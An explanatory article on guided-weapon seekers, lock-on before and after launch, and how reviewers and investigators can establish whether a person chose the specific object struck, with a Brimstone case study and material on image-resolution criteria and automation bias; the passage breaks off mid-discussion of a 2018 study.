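# Lock-on before launch, lock-on after launch, and whether a human chose the target

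## How guided weapons find a target, and what locking on means

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb, torpedo or drone that can change its path after release. Many carry a seeker, which is a sensor and processor that detect an object and steer the weapon towards it. Lock-on is the moment the seeker starts tracking one object or signal and using it to guide the weapon. In lock-on before launch (LOBL), the seeker is already tracking the object when the crew releases the weapon. In lock-on after launch (LOAL), the seeker finds an object and starts tracking it once the weapon is in flight.

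The terms "lock-on before launch" and "lock-on after launch" describe when a machine began tracking a target, not who chose it. A naval officer may pick one ship on a radar screen, fire, and leave the seeker to find that ship ten minutes later. An air-defence computer may pick an aircraft and fire at it before any person has looked at it. People still often mistakenly assume that an early lock means a human chose the target and a late lock means a machine did.

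The difference matters to both reviewers and investigators. A reviewer, usually a military lawyer or engineer, judges a weapon before armed forces buy or use it, and uses design documents and test results to determine whether it allows a person to choose the object. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a Department of Defense policy directive, requires US services to carry out such a legal review for weapons with autonomous functions. An investigator examines a strike afterwards, perhaps because it destroyed a bus instead of the truck the crew expected, and uses logs, video and wreckage to determine whether a person chose the object.

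### What a seeker senses

Seekers respond to physical signals. The main ones are these:

| Signal | Where the energy comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Engines, exhaust and warm surfaces of the object | Sidewinder air-to-air missile |
| Visible image | Daylight reflected from the scene | Walleye glide bomb |
| Radar echo | A transmitter in the weapon or elsewhere | Longbow Hellfire anti-tank missile |
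| Radar emission | The object's own radar | Shrike anti-radar missile |
| Reflected laser light | A laser that a person or aircraft points at the object | Laser-guided Hellfire |
| Underwater sound | Propellers, or the echo of a sonar pulse | Homing torpedoes |

Engineers classify seekers by the source of the energy they detect. Palumbo's *Guest Editor's Introduction* (2010), an overview of homing missiles from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes three types. A passive seeker transmits nothing and detects energy coming from the object. An active seeker transmits its own energy and homes on the echo. A semi-active seeker follows energy that a separate source, on the launching aircraft or nearby, directs at the object.

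This classification bears on who chose the target. In a semi-active system, Palumbo writes, the illuminating source is "largely responsible for target selection". Whoever holds the laser spot on a vehicle is directing the missile to that vehicle. A missile with an active seeker needs no outside help once it has locked on, so evidence that a person chose the target has to come from other sources. Passive seekers measure an object's direction but do not readily measure its distance, so two heat sources on nearly the same bearing, one near and one far, can be hard to tell apart by direction alone.

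A signal is also a poor guide to identity, since tanks and tractors both have hot engines. Designers therefore give some weapons a target profile, a stored description such as a radar signature or a set of image features, which the weapon compares with what it senses. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the method in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The software compares a possible target with a library of approved ones, and the weapon does not attack if there is no match. Such a profile describes a class of target, so two tanks of the same model fit it equally well, and a match cannot show which one a commander had in mind.

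### The order of events in an attack

Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it "detect-to-engage" or the "kill chain". In a simple case, a crew finds an object by eye, camera or radar and identifies it, for example as an enemy tank. Someone then designates it, which means marking that particular object for attack with a cursor, a laser spot or another method. The crew releases the weapon, its seeker acquires and tracks the object, and the weapon hits it.

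Real attacks often depart from this order. In LOBL, the weapon acquires the target before release, and a weapon that searches an area may be launched without any target having been designated. The target may also have been chosen long before the flight. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe how NATO forces choose what to attack. Staff develop, check and rank targets in the second of six phases, and match a weapon to each one only in the third. On this account, target selection runs through several phases and need not be directly connected to the use of a weapon. A pilot may be attacking a target that headquarters staff chose days earlier, in which case an investigator who examines only the pilot's decisions will miss whoever chose it.

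Palumbo divides a missile's flight into boost, midcourse and terminal phases, though some missiles skip boost, midcourse or both. During boost, the missile gains speed and steers using its own motion sensors. In midcourse, it receives outside information to bring it near the target. The seeker takes over in the terminal phase, which can begin from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact. A long-range missile may therefore spend most of its flight without a lock, travelling towards a place where people or data from other sensors indicate the target will be.

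### Why weapons lock on before or after launch

Lock-on before launch (LOBL) requires the object to be in the seeker's view at release. Palumbo gives the example of short-range missiles that home for their entire flight. The launcher swivels to point the missile, the seeker acquires the target, and the missile starts homing as soon as it leaves. This appeals to anyone concerned with human choice because the crew has a chance to check the lock before firing. However, the seeker's range limits the shot, and a crew with a clear view of the enemy is usually visible to the enemy too.

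With lock-on after launch (LOAL), the seeker doesn't need to have the target in view before the missile is fired, which can increase the missile's usable range. During operational testing of the AIM-9X Block II Sidewinder, FlightGlobal reported that firing without the seeker locked on would let American pilots engage aircraft from further away than the previous version allowed. A data link helps by sending the missile updates from the launching aircraft.

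Lock-on after launch also suits stealth aircraft, which carry missiles inside closed bays where a heat seeker can't detect a target. According to FlightGlobal, Lockheed Martin built a launcher for the F-22 fighter that pushes the Sidewinder missile nose-first out of its bay before firing, to widen the seeker's field of view. A missile that can lock on in flight has much less need for such a launcher.

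The third reason is cover. In 1995 the US Army tested the Longbow Apache, an attack helicopter with a new radar and a radar-guided Hellfire missile, against a battalion-sized mock enemy. According to DOT&E's *Longbow Apache*, a fiscal-year 1999 report by the Pentagon's operational test office, crews frequently overrode the automatic selection of firing mode and launched from behind cover without first locking on, which significantly improved their survival. But the Army had not validated the technique with live missiles, and the Pentagon asked for more tests.

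Those tests combined computer simulation, flights with the seeker carried on an aircraft, and live shots at moving armoured vehicles. The test procedure had crews locate a target before firing. The missile's chance of then acquiring and hitting that target depended strongly on the target's range, its speed and angle of movement, the delay between locating it and firing, and the software's ability to reject background clutter. Testers suspended the live shots at the fourth of eight because the system was producing many unexplained false returns on possible targets.

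The term acquisition basket exists because of that gap between the place a crew had in mind and the place a seeker searches. The basket is the area or volume in which the seeker can find and lock onto an object once it switches on. What the basket contains matters more than its size, but both become harder to control as time passes. Suppose a ship steams at 20 knots and a missile arrives ten minutes after the last sighting. The ship may be anywhere within about 6 kilometres of where the crew saw it, a circle of about 120 square kilometres. If the missile arrives after twenty minutes, the radius doubles and the area quadruples to about 480 square kilometres. A seeker may have to search much of that circle. Work recounts that the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew a radar search pattern to do this.

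If the chosen ship is alone in the seeker's acquisition basket, a missile that locks on after launch will lock onto that ship or nothing. If a ferry is also there, the officer's choice no longer determines which vessel the missile will strike. The Department of Defense uses the phrase "acquisition basket" in its test for classifying LOAL weapons.

### Fire and forget

"Fire and forget" means that the operator does not have to guide the weapon after release, whether it locks on before or after launch. The Longbow Hellfire, a fire-and-forget missile, can do either, according to Army Technology's *Longbow missile*.

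With the older laser-guided Hellfire, the time of lock-on reveals little about who chose the target. According to a US Army helicopter manual, *TM 1-1520-238-10*, the difference between lock-on before launch (LOBL) and lock-on after launch (LOAL) depends only on whether the crew fires the laser designator before or after launching the missile. Somebody has to aim the laser at the target either way, and in a LOAL shot they may do so well after the missile has gone.

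A target can also be selected before launch without a human choosing it. Work describes the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. Once an operator has activated such a mode, the system can select and engage targets by itself, under supervision.

The term "fire and forget" is used inconsistently. Work defines fire-and-forget munitions as ones that home on targets or aimpoints "selected by human operators", so human choice is part of his definition, and he includes laser-guided weapons. The Department of Defense directive groups laser-guided munitions with those an operator guides manually. A reviewer who sees "fire and forget" in a manufacturer's brochure should read it as a description of the operator's workload after release and look for separate proof that a person chose the target.

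### From homing torpedoes to attack drones

Some weapons found their targets after release before the term "lock-on after launch" existed. The US Navy's Mk 24 torpedo, known as Fido, entered combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it near a submerged submarine, and it began to circle. Four underwater microphones around its body picked up propeller noise, and a control circuit moved the rudders to steer it towards the stronger signal. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* dates its first sinking of a submarine to 14 May 1943 and credits it with 37 in all.

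Fido could not tell one propeller from another. Tom Pelick, a torpedo engineer, recounts in an article for the Naval Submarine League that a prototype in early testing chased a distant fishing boat and disappeared. The Navy responded by limiting what Fido could reach. A depth control stopped the torpedo from homing above about 40 feet, which protected surface ships, and Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when working alongside friendly surface forces hunting submarines. The crew chose a submarine to attack, and these precautions kept Fido from homing on most other vessels, although one torpedo did chase the British carrier HMS *Biter*.

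Two years later the Navy had the Bat, a glide bomb with its own radar. NIST, the US standards institute whose predecessor built the Bat, calls it the first fully automated guided missile used in combat. A patrol squadron launched the first two in action on 23 April 1945, against shipping in Balikpapan harbour, Borneo, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *23 Apr 1945*. The Navy made the weapon public that December. The Otago Daily Times' *Controlled by Radar* (1945), reporting the announcement, said the crew sighted the target, pointed the Bat at it and "touched a button", and the missile flew to that ship even if it was in a convoy and changed course.

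In practice, the Bat tended to home on docks and mountains when it was used near land, and the Navy withdrew it in the early 1950s (Parsch, 2003, *Bureau of Standards SWOD MK 9/ASM-N-2 Bat*). There was seldom any doubt that a crew had chosen a ship, but the radar might not have been following it.

Another American glide bomb of the period, the GB-4, instead had a camera in its nose that sent live pictures to an operator in the launching aircraft, as *From World War II to Drone Wars* (2025) describes. Weapons of the following decades developed both ideas. Heat-seeking Sidewinders reached combat in 1958. In Vietnam the US Air Force used laser-guided bombs, electro-optical bombs and Shrike missiles that homed on enemy radars, all of which appear in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Target Designators and Precision Guided Munitions*.

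Later designs left more of the search to the weapon. The CBU-105, which the United States used in Iraq in 2003, flies to a group of vehicles that a person has chosen and releases 40 small munitions, each of which can pick its own vehicle from the group. The experimental LOCAAS could search 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. The Pentagon never fielded it because, Work writes, its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high.

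Current missiles mix these methods. The AIM-9X Block II, which is in service, has both a data link and lock-on after launch, according to DOT&E's *AIM-9X Air-to-Air Missile Upgrade Block II*. According to DOT&E, the American JAGM missile combines a laser sensor and a radar in one seeker, so an investigator cannot tell from the model alone whether the missile followed a person's laser spot or its own radar echo.

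A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait or search over an area before it attacks. Most take off with no target in view, so any lock comes after launch. On some, an operator watches video from the drone and marks one vehicle on the screen, perhaps half an hour into the flight. On others, software compares the camera's images with a target profile and attacks a match. Both types lock on after launch, but a person chooses the specific target only in the first.

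## Reconstructing an engagement to find who picked the object

The moment of lock-on is one entry in a longer record. To find out who picked an object, a reviewer or investigator should first put the whole engagement in order of time, from the first report of the object to impact. The timeline should answer four questions:

1. When did someone designate the object?
2. Who designated it?
3. What information did that person have?
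4. Could anyone change or stop the choice afterwards?

A reviewer answers these questions for each way forces intend to use the weapon, and an investigator answers them for one attack. In both cases "the object" means a particular vehicle, ship or building. An answer such as "the commander designated enemy tanks" identifies only a class, so it doesn't establish whether anyone picked the tank that was destroyed.

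### Building the timeline

A target is often designated more than once. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes NATO's planning process, in which headquarters staff may approve a target days or weeks before an attack. At that stage the target is only a description on file, so the people who carry out the attack must make a positive identification just beforehand, matching the description to a real object. Sari calls this step individuation, which means confirming that this particular object is the one to attack, and not only that its class may be attacked.

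The timeline needs separate entries for approval and individuation. If the individuation entry is missing, the record shows that somebody approved an attack on a described object, but not that anybody matched the description to the object the weapon hit.

Several people may share the work, so naming "the operator" is rarely enough to identify who designated the object. According to the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, not every member of a command carries out every legal duty in an attack, and firing a weapon may be only one part of the attack. The pilot who releases a missile may be acting on a soldier's choice, made on the ground a minute earlier. The timeline should give each person's role and how they marked the object.

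The entry on information should cover what the person could see, what others had told them and how old that information was. The timeline should at least record whether the operator had a live view or only a map position, though testing is needed to determine how well they could see the object. The entry should also separate what the person knew from what software proposed. Sari observes that automated tools sometimes inform a decision that remains open and sometimes leave the person only to confirm. An operator who clicked "accept" on a box that a computer had drawn around a vehicle did designate it, but the investigator needs to know what other information the operator had.

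People often give too much weight to the power to stop an attack. It counts as evidence of human choice when the person saw the particular object, had time to reject it and knew that the decision was theirs. A crew that carefully picks one tank has chosen it even if nobody can recall the missile they fire. But an abort button is not evidence of who chose the object if the operator had no picture of what the weapon was approaching. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, reports that as air defence operators moved from controlling systems to supervising them, some appear to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was making its targeting decisions.

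Suppose a patrol reports an armed truck at 14:02. At 14:06 a soldier who directs aircraft from the ground finds the truck through binoculars and asks a helicopter crew to attack it. The crew fires from behind a ridge at 14:09. Ten seconds later the soldier puts a laser spot on the truck, and the missile's seeker locks onto the reflection and follows it to impact. The full timeline shows that a person designated the truck, by voice at 14:06 and by laser just after 14:09, while watching it live and able to move the spot away. Someone who saw only the release and the lock in a log might conclude that the missile found its own target in flight.

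If the crew had fired a radar-guided missile instead, the entries up to release would be identical. There would be no human entries after release, so the investigator would need other evidence that the missile locked onto that truck.

### Five arrangements

Most engagements fit one of five arrangements. For each one, the table shows when the weapon locks on and who or what determines which object it hits.

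| Arrangement | Documented example | Time of lock | What determines the object hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's lock before release | Laser Hellfire, LOBL | Before release | The person aiming the laser |
| Laser spot after release | Laser Hellfire, LOAL | In flight | The person aiming the laser |
| Confirmation by video link | Spike-type missiles; SPICE-250 bomb with a person in the loop | Usually in flight | The person who marks or confirms the object on screen |
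| Known object, unaided seeker | Radar Hellfire, LOAL | In flight | A person picks the object, but the seeker determines which one the missile hits |
| Area search | Brimstone in the RAF's "indirect" mode | In flight | A person picks the class and area, and the seeker determines the object |

Four of the five cases normally involve a lock in flight. In two of those four, a person still determines which object is hit, so the choice can be entirely human even when the weapon locks on after launch. The seeker determines which object is hit only when it must find a known object on its own or search an area for a target.

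Who chose the target depends on the engagement, not on the model of weapon. The United States' *Characterization of the systems under consideration* (2020), a statement at the Geneva talks, gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. An operator may identify one tank and fire the missile at it, or may send the same missile to loiter over an area and engage whatever tanks it finds. US practice classifies the first use as semi-autonomous and the second as autonomous. An investigator therefore cannot determine who chose the target just by identifying the missile from its wreckage.

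#### Lock before release, and the laser Hellfire

When an operator locks the seeker onto an object before release, the designation and the lock happen close together, and the investigator has to confirm that both concern the same object. A laser-guided missile follows the laser spot for as long as it can detect it. If the person aiming the laser lets the spot slide from a truck to the wall behind it, the lock at release no longer shows what the missile will hit. The investigator therefore needs a log that runs to impact, even when the crew had a good lock before firing.

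In a LOAL shot with the same missile, the laser comes on after launch. *TM 1-1520-238-10*, the Apache manual, lists three preset flight paths for these shots. The paths change the missile's route, but it still homes on whatever the laser is marking. Lockheed Martin's *AGM-114R Multi-Purpose HELLFIRE II*, a 2023 product card, gives a range of up to 8 kilometres for a LOAL shot from an aircraft at an altitude of about 900 metres. At that distance, and especially from behind cover, the crew may never see the object, and someone else may be aiming the laser.

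Readers can easily misunderstand the word "autonomously" in descriptions of these missiles. According to Lockheed Martin's card, crews can use the missile "autonomously or with remote designation". The card lists semi-active laser as the only guidance, so "autonomously" can only sensibly mean that the launching aircraft supplies its own laser spot. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to build JAGM and Hellfire II radar- and laser-guided missiles* reports that these missiles can "seek out their targets autonomously", which sounds as if they choose the targets themselves. A reviewer who sees the word in a brochure should ask who or what is making the laser spot.

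According to *Boeing/Lockheed Martin (Rockwell/Martin Marietta) AGM-114 Hellfire*, a history of the missile, crews firing a salvo can attack several targets almost at once with a separate laser on each, or fire in quick succession while one laser moves from target to target. If four missiles hit four vehicles and one of the vehicles was a bus, the investigator has to establish which laser each missile was following and who was aiming it.

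#### Confirmation through a video link

Some weapons, including the longer-range versions of Israel's Spike missile, let an operator choose or confirm the object after release. A fibre-optic cable or radio link carries the seeker's picture to the gunner, who can mark or change the target while the missile is in flight. The gunner may then have a closer view than anyone had at launch, so a later choice can be based on better information.

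"Human in the loop", the usual label for this arrangement, covers a range of tasks. Sari examines the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from Rafael, which also makes Spike. By Rafael's account, the pilot picks a type of target and allocates a particular target to each weapon. Near the target area, the bomb uses automatic target recognition, which is software that classifies sensed objects, for example as tanks or ships. The bomb compares its camera's view with characteristics learned before the strike, then homes either by itself or with a human in the loop. To judge whether that person chose the object, a reviewer needs to know whether the bomb waits for the person to confirm it or carries on unless the person objects, because the video is the same in both cases.

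A setting can change how the same bomb's target is chosen. If a person confirms the object on screen, the choice is human; otherwise, the SPICE-250 looks for a known object by itself. Rafael has also said that the user's policy and rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may open fire, determine whether the weapon may attack a different object when it cannot find the assigned one. Sari adds that Rafael has mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. With that option on, the pilot's allocation would no longer reliably show what the bomb hit.

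#### A known object that the seeker must find alone

Here a person picks the object before release, and the weapon must then find it without help. The US working paper gives the example of an operator who identifies an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile at it. The missile matches radar emissions against its target profile and guides itself to the system the operator meant to strike. A radar-guided Hellfire works similarly when a crew fires it from behind cover at a tank they have already located, and the missile uses its own radar to find the tank.

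The United States argues that this use raises almost no new legal issue, because the operator is aiming at a specific target, just as with a simpler weapon, and the software only improves accuracy. The argument holds only if the software engages the correct target accurately and consistently, a condition the paper itself sets. This is harder than it sounds, because two radars of the same type transmitting within the acquisition basket would both fit the profile.

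For this arrangement, the investigator therefore has to establish separately that a person chose an object and that the weapon hit that object. The crew's records can prove the first, but no record from before launch can prove the second. A report that treats the two as one finding may credit a person with choosing something they never saw.

#### A search for any member of a class

In an area search, nobody designates the object the weapon hits. The US working paper describes a commander who activates a system against targets not known at the time, such as incoming rockets, or who lays anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radars, can be launched without anyone knowing where its target is.

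In these engagements, people still approve the target class, draw the area, write the target profile and set how close a match must be before the weapon attacks. They also write the rule that ranks objects when several qualify. An investigator should attribute those choices to whoever made them, but should not treat them as a choice of the particular vehicle. The distinction matters most when the weapon hits a valid member of the class that a commander would have spared, such as a tank parked beside a clinic.

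### Brimstone

Britain's Brimstone missile has used several of these arrangements under the same name. It was first built to stop Soviet-style tank columns, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) later used it against single targets in Afghanistan and Libya.

In 1999 a defence minister told Parliament that the missile was meant to weaken an enemy's armour "as early and as far forward as possible". The answer, in Hansard's *HC Deb 04 February 1999 vol 324 cc739-40W* (1999), lists the targets as main battle tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2006* (2006) includes the same three classes among the missile's key requirements, along with "autonomous operation after launch". The auditors said the autonomy was meant to keep the aircraft safe, since a crew that does not have to guide a missile can spend less time exposed to enemy fire.

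Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, quotes the RAF's description of two ways to use the radar-guided missile. In direct mode, the pilot selects the target with a sight on the aircraft. In indirect mode, the crew launches when the targets and their position are not visible from the aircraft. So the same missile could be looking for the target the pilot selected in one attack and for any target of a certain class in the next.

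In October 2005, according to Think Defence, the RAF fired 31 Brimstones at tanks, guns and personnel carriers on a range in California, and 30 hit their targets. Crews had designated the targets with a targeting pod or through a head-up display, which projects information in front of the pilot. The trial is therefore good evidence about shots at targets a crew had already picked, but much weaker evidence about indirect mode, where the missile has to select among vehicles that nobody has seen from the aircraft.

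Brimstone was delayed and did not enter service until March 2005. The National Audit Office (2000) reported that the Ministry of Defence had ordered American Maverick missiles in September 2000 to cover part of the gap. The ministry considered Maverick ideal for single targets where the risk of collateral damage was high and rules of engagement were therefore tight, as over Kosovo, and described Brimstone as a weapon for massed armoured formations. When the RAF was looking for a new anti-tank weapon in 1982, Maverick had fallen short partly because it could not detect and recognise targets by itself.

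Think Defence writes that the maker offered a laser-guided Brimstone in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, the ministry made an urgent request for a laser seeker and improved software in 2007. The result, Dual Mode Brimstone, flew its first operational sortie over Iraq on 18 December 2008. It kept the radar mode, and the crew could select the guidance mode from the cockpit.

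#### Did rules of engagement require the laser?

Think Defence says the change was made because forces in Iraq and Afghanistan lacked a small precision weapon with a person in the loop "to satisfy stringent rules of engagement". It says crews also needed to attack buildings and other targets without armour. Hawser's defence magazine article *Fire and Brimstone* instead emphasises the urgent requirement in Afghanistan for a missile accurate to less than a metre in confined or urban areas.

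The maker's material supports more than one of these explanations. MBDA's *Brimstone 18* (2018) advertises an "operator-in-the-loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement". It also assigns the laser-only mode to stationary targets that return little or no radar echo. A radar-only missile would have struggled against such targets whatever the rules required.

Parliamentary and audit records show that the original missile was to operate by itself after launch, and that by 2000 the ministry was linking tight rules of engagement to a different weapon. The UK government's *New £14 million contract boosts Brimstone missile stocks* confirms that Tornado crews carried the missile in Afghanistan and used it over Libya. But the audit reports and the 1999 answer predate the 2007 request, so they cannot show why the ministry made it. The rules-of-engagement explanation is plausible, but a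 reviewer should cite it as reported, not confirmed.

It also needs more precise wording. A pilot who selects a tank through a sight and fires a radar-guided Brimstone is in the loop, at least until release. The laser let the pilot influence the missile in flight as well. Applying the four questions to Brimstone shows the difference.

| Question | Radar, indirect mode | Radar, direct mode | Laser mode |
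|---|---|---|---|
| When did someone designate the object? | Nobody designated an individual vehicle | Before release | From the moment the laser is on the object |
| Who designated it? | Nobody; planners or crew chose the class and area | The pilot | The person aiming the laser |
| On what information? | Intelligence about enemy forces in the area | The view through an aircraft sight | The view of the person aiming the laser |
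| Could anyone change the choice afterwards? | Not by guiding the missile | Not by guiding the missile | Yes, by moving the laser spot |

#### What the current missile leaves open

MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) lists three modes for the current missile: laser only, combined laser and radar for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget for attacking several targets simultaneously. In the combined mode, a person may have pointed the laser at one car while the radar was tracking another close by. The investigator therefore needs to know which sensor was guiding the missile at impact and whether the radar track began on the object under the laser spot.

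A public account of an attack can leave out how the targets were picked, as Think Defence's account of two attacks in Libya in 2011 does. In July, a single Dual Mode Brimstone destroyed a T-55 tank in an alleyway without damaging the buildings around it. In September, near Sebha, a salvo destroyed eight vehicles in a large concentration of armour. The account doesn't say whether a person marked the tank with a laser, or whether the missiles' seekers determined which of the eight vehicles each missile hit. At Sebha, someone may have assigned each missile to its own vehicle, or someone may have chosen the group and left the seekers to select vehicles within it. Either method could have destroyed the same eight vehicles, so the result doesn't show which was used.

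The question now arises for drones as well. On 19 October 2026 the ministry said that clearances were in place for Brimstone 3 on the Protector, the RAF's new remotely piloted aircraft. In 2012, ministers answering questions about the Reaper, an earlier drone that had by then fired 293 Hellfires in Afghanistan, said that "all weapons employment depends upon commands from the flight crew" (reproduced in Battle Updates). Such an assurance covers the decision to release a weapon. It is strong evidence that a person chose the target of a laser-guided missile, since someone also has to aim the laser, but much weaker evidence for a fire-and-forget missile, because a crew can command the release and still leave the seeker to find the object.

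### Information a reviewer should demand

The evidence for the timeline has to come from the armed forces and the manufacturer. Watts, who helped compile catalogues of air-defence systems and loitering munitions from public sources such as brochures and press reports, concludes that one generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike from such material.

For every arrangement, the reviewer should ask for a log that uses a single clock to time designation, release, lock, any loss of lock, and impact. The US working paper suggests that automatic system logs could help investigators examine how a weapon performed and how people used it. But a missile usually destroys any recorder it carries, so the reviewer should find out which data reach the aircraft or ground station before impact and how long they are kept.

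The reviewer should also ask for a written account of how forces intend to use the weapon and a list of the settings that users can change. The United States warns that a weapon developed and tested for one use may cause unanticipated problems in another. A weapon tested only against targets that crews had already picked should get further review before anyone uses it to search an area.

Each arrangement then calls for its own evidence:

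- For an operator's lock before release, the reviewer needs the image or sensor data on which the operator designated the object, and proof that the seeker was tracking the same object at release. Test results should show how often the lock moves to something else in flight.
- For a laser spot after release, the records should identify who aimed the laser, from where and with what view. They should match each missile to its laser, show when the laser was on, and include the messages between the crew and the person aiming it. The manufacturer should explain what the missile does if no spot appears.
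- For confirmation by video link, the reviewer should see the video at the quality and delay the operator experienced, with the time of the confirming command. The design documents should state whether the weapon needs that command in order to attack, and what it does if the link fails.
- For a known object that the seeker must find alone, the reviewer needs the object's last known position and the time of that sighting, the data passed to the weapon, the target profile, and whatever was known about similar objects nearby. The manufacturer should state whether the weapon can attack something else when it fails to find the assigned object. After a strike, the investigator needs seeker data, video or wreckage that identifies the object actually hit.
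- For an area search, the reviewer should obtain the order that set the area, the time limit and the permitted classes, with the names of those who approved the target profile and the matching threshold. The file should also contain the rule for ranking several matches, the intelligence on civilians and friendly forces in the area, and any means of ending the search. If the manufacturer or the armed force claims that a person chose the individual object, the reviewer should ask for the entry in the timeline where that happened.

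## Testing a lock made before launch

When a crew locks a missile onto a truck before firing, the lock is good evidence that a person chose the truck only if the operator could tell what the object was and the missile stayed on it until impact.

### Could the operator tell what the object was?

The usual starting point is the Johnson criteria, a set of figures from 1958. John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, studied how much detail an imaging system had to show before people could do a given task with the picture. He measured detail as the number of line pairs, or cycles, that an observer could just make out across the width of the object. A line pair is a dark bar next to a light bar. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the values at which a group of observers had a 50% chance of success.

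| Task | Line pairs across the object | What the observer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 ± 0.25 | Something of military interest is there |
| Orientation | 1.4 ± 0.35 | Which way it is facing |
| Recognition | 4.0 ± 0.8 | Its class, such as jeep or tank |
| Identification | 6.4 ± 1.5 | Which member of the class, such as a T-72 tank |

"Identification" here means only knowing what model a target is. An operator who identifies a tank as a T-72 may not know whether it is the T-72 that headquarters approved for attack. Establishing that it is the same tank (individuation) usually requires something besides a sharp picture, such as unbroken observation since the first report or a soldier nearby who can see it.

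A digital camera needs at least two pixels to show a line pair, one for the dark bar and one for the light. Recognition therefore takes about 8 pixels across the object and identification about 13.

Suppose each pixel of a camera covers 1 milliradian, or 1 metre at a distance of 1 kilometre, and the operator is looking at a vehicle 2.3 metres across. At 500 metres each pixel covers half a metre, so the vehicle spans 4.6 pixels, or 2.3 line pairs. That is enough to detect it but not to recognise it. Recognition requires 8 pixels, which the vehicle reaches at about 290 metres, and identification requires 12.8 pixels, which it reaches at about 180 metres.

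These distances give only even odds. Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce an equation from 1974 that converts line pairs into a probability:

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

Here r is the number of line pairs across the object divided by the number needed for a 50% chance. In the example, the operator at 500 metres has about a 15% chance of recognising the vehicle and a 5% chance of identifying it. A 90% chance of identification requires roughly 11 line pairs, so the operator would have to be within about 100 metres. An investigator who treats 180 metres as "the identification range" is assuming far too much certainty, because the chance of identification at that distance is only about 50%.

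If the same camera zooms in until each pixel covers a quarter of a milliradian, these distances all quadruple, and recognition is possible at about 1,150 metres. The investigator therefore needs the zoom setting at the moment of designation as well as the range.

#### What has replaced the criteria

Johnson's original figures did not account for clutter. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which the line pairs needed for a 50% chance of detection rose from 0.5 in a simple scene to 2.5 in a cluttered one. In 1990 an American model called ACQUIRE changed the values to 0.75 for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. It also measured the object in two dimensions, so a reviewer can't simply put its numbers into the example above, which uses only width.

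The US Army then developed a different measure, described in full in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004). Johnson's method rates a camera by the finest detail visible at the target's average contrast, so two cameras with the same limit get the same rating even if one shows larger features much more clearly. At every level of detail, from coarse to fine, the TTP metric divides the target's contrast by the minimum contrast an observer needs and takes the square root. It then adds up the results across all levels. The square root gives less weight to contrast that is already well above the minimum.

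Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that the Johnson criteria generally underestimate how well cameras that build an image from pixels perform, so the distances in the example may be too short for a good modern camera. The criteria are still useful as a quick check on a claim that an operator "clearly identified" a vehicle only four or five pixels wide. A formal review should use the newer metric and trial results.

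Neither method can establish what one operator saw on one day. The TTP model predicts an average over a group of trained observers and a group of vehicles. If three observers each look at three vehicles and get six of the nine answers right, the probability of a correct answer is 0.67, although one observer may have got all three right and another only one. Sjaardema and colleagues note that models rarely include differences between observers.

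The answer also depends on what else the object could have been. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs consider the question "at what range can I identify a T72" incomplete. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used T-72s, while Egypt, a member of the coalition against Iraq, owned both Soviet T-62s and American M60s. A T-72 is much easier to tell from an M60 than from a T-62. In the Army's tests, removing three lookalikes from a set of twelve vehicles raised the probability of identifying the other nine.

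A reviewer should ask which vehicles appeared in the manufacturer's trials. If all the vehicles were military, the results give little evidence of whether an operator could tell an armed pickup from a farmer's.

### When software suggests the target

Some sights use automatic target recognition to draw a box around a possible target, which the operator then accepts or rejects. This can help operators find things they would otherwise miss, but it also creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies.

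In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

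On the easier trials, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. A reviewer who wants to know how often people accept a wrong suggestion needs the higher figures.

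Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often (8.5% against 4.6%) when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. Investigators should therefore record what a crew has been told about its software.

The 8.3% is not a reliable estimate for real crews. The cadets answered a survey, with no one's life at stake. More importantly, they committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator whose screen already has a box on it may never form a judgment of their own.

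Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018). They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of computer-generated landscapes. For one group, the software sometimes placed a tank icon over a house. The share of correct cues varied from 25% to 100%.

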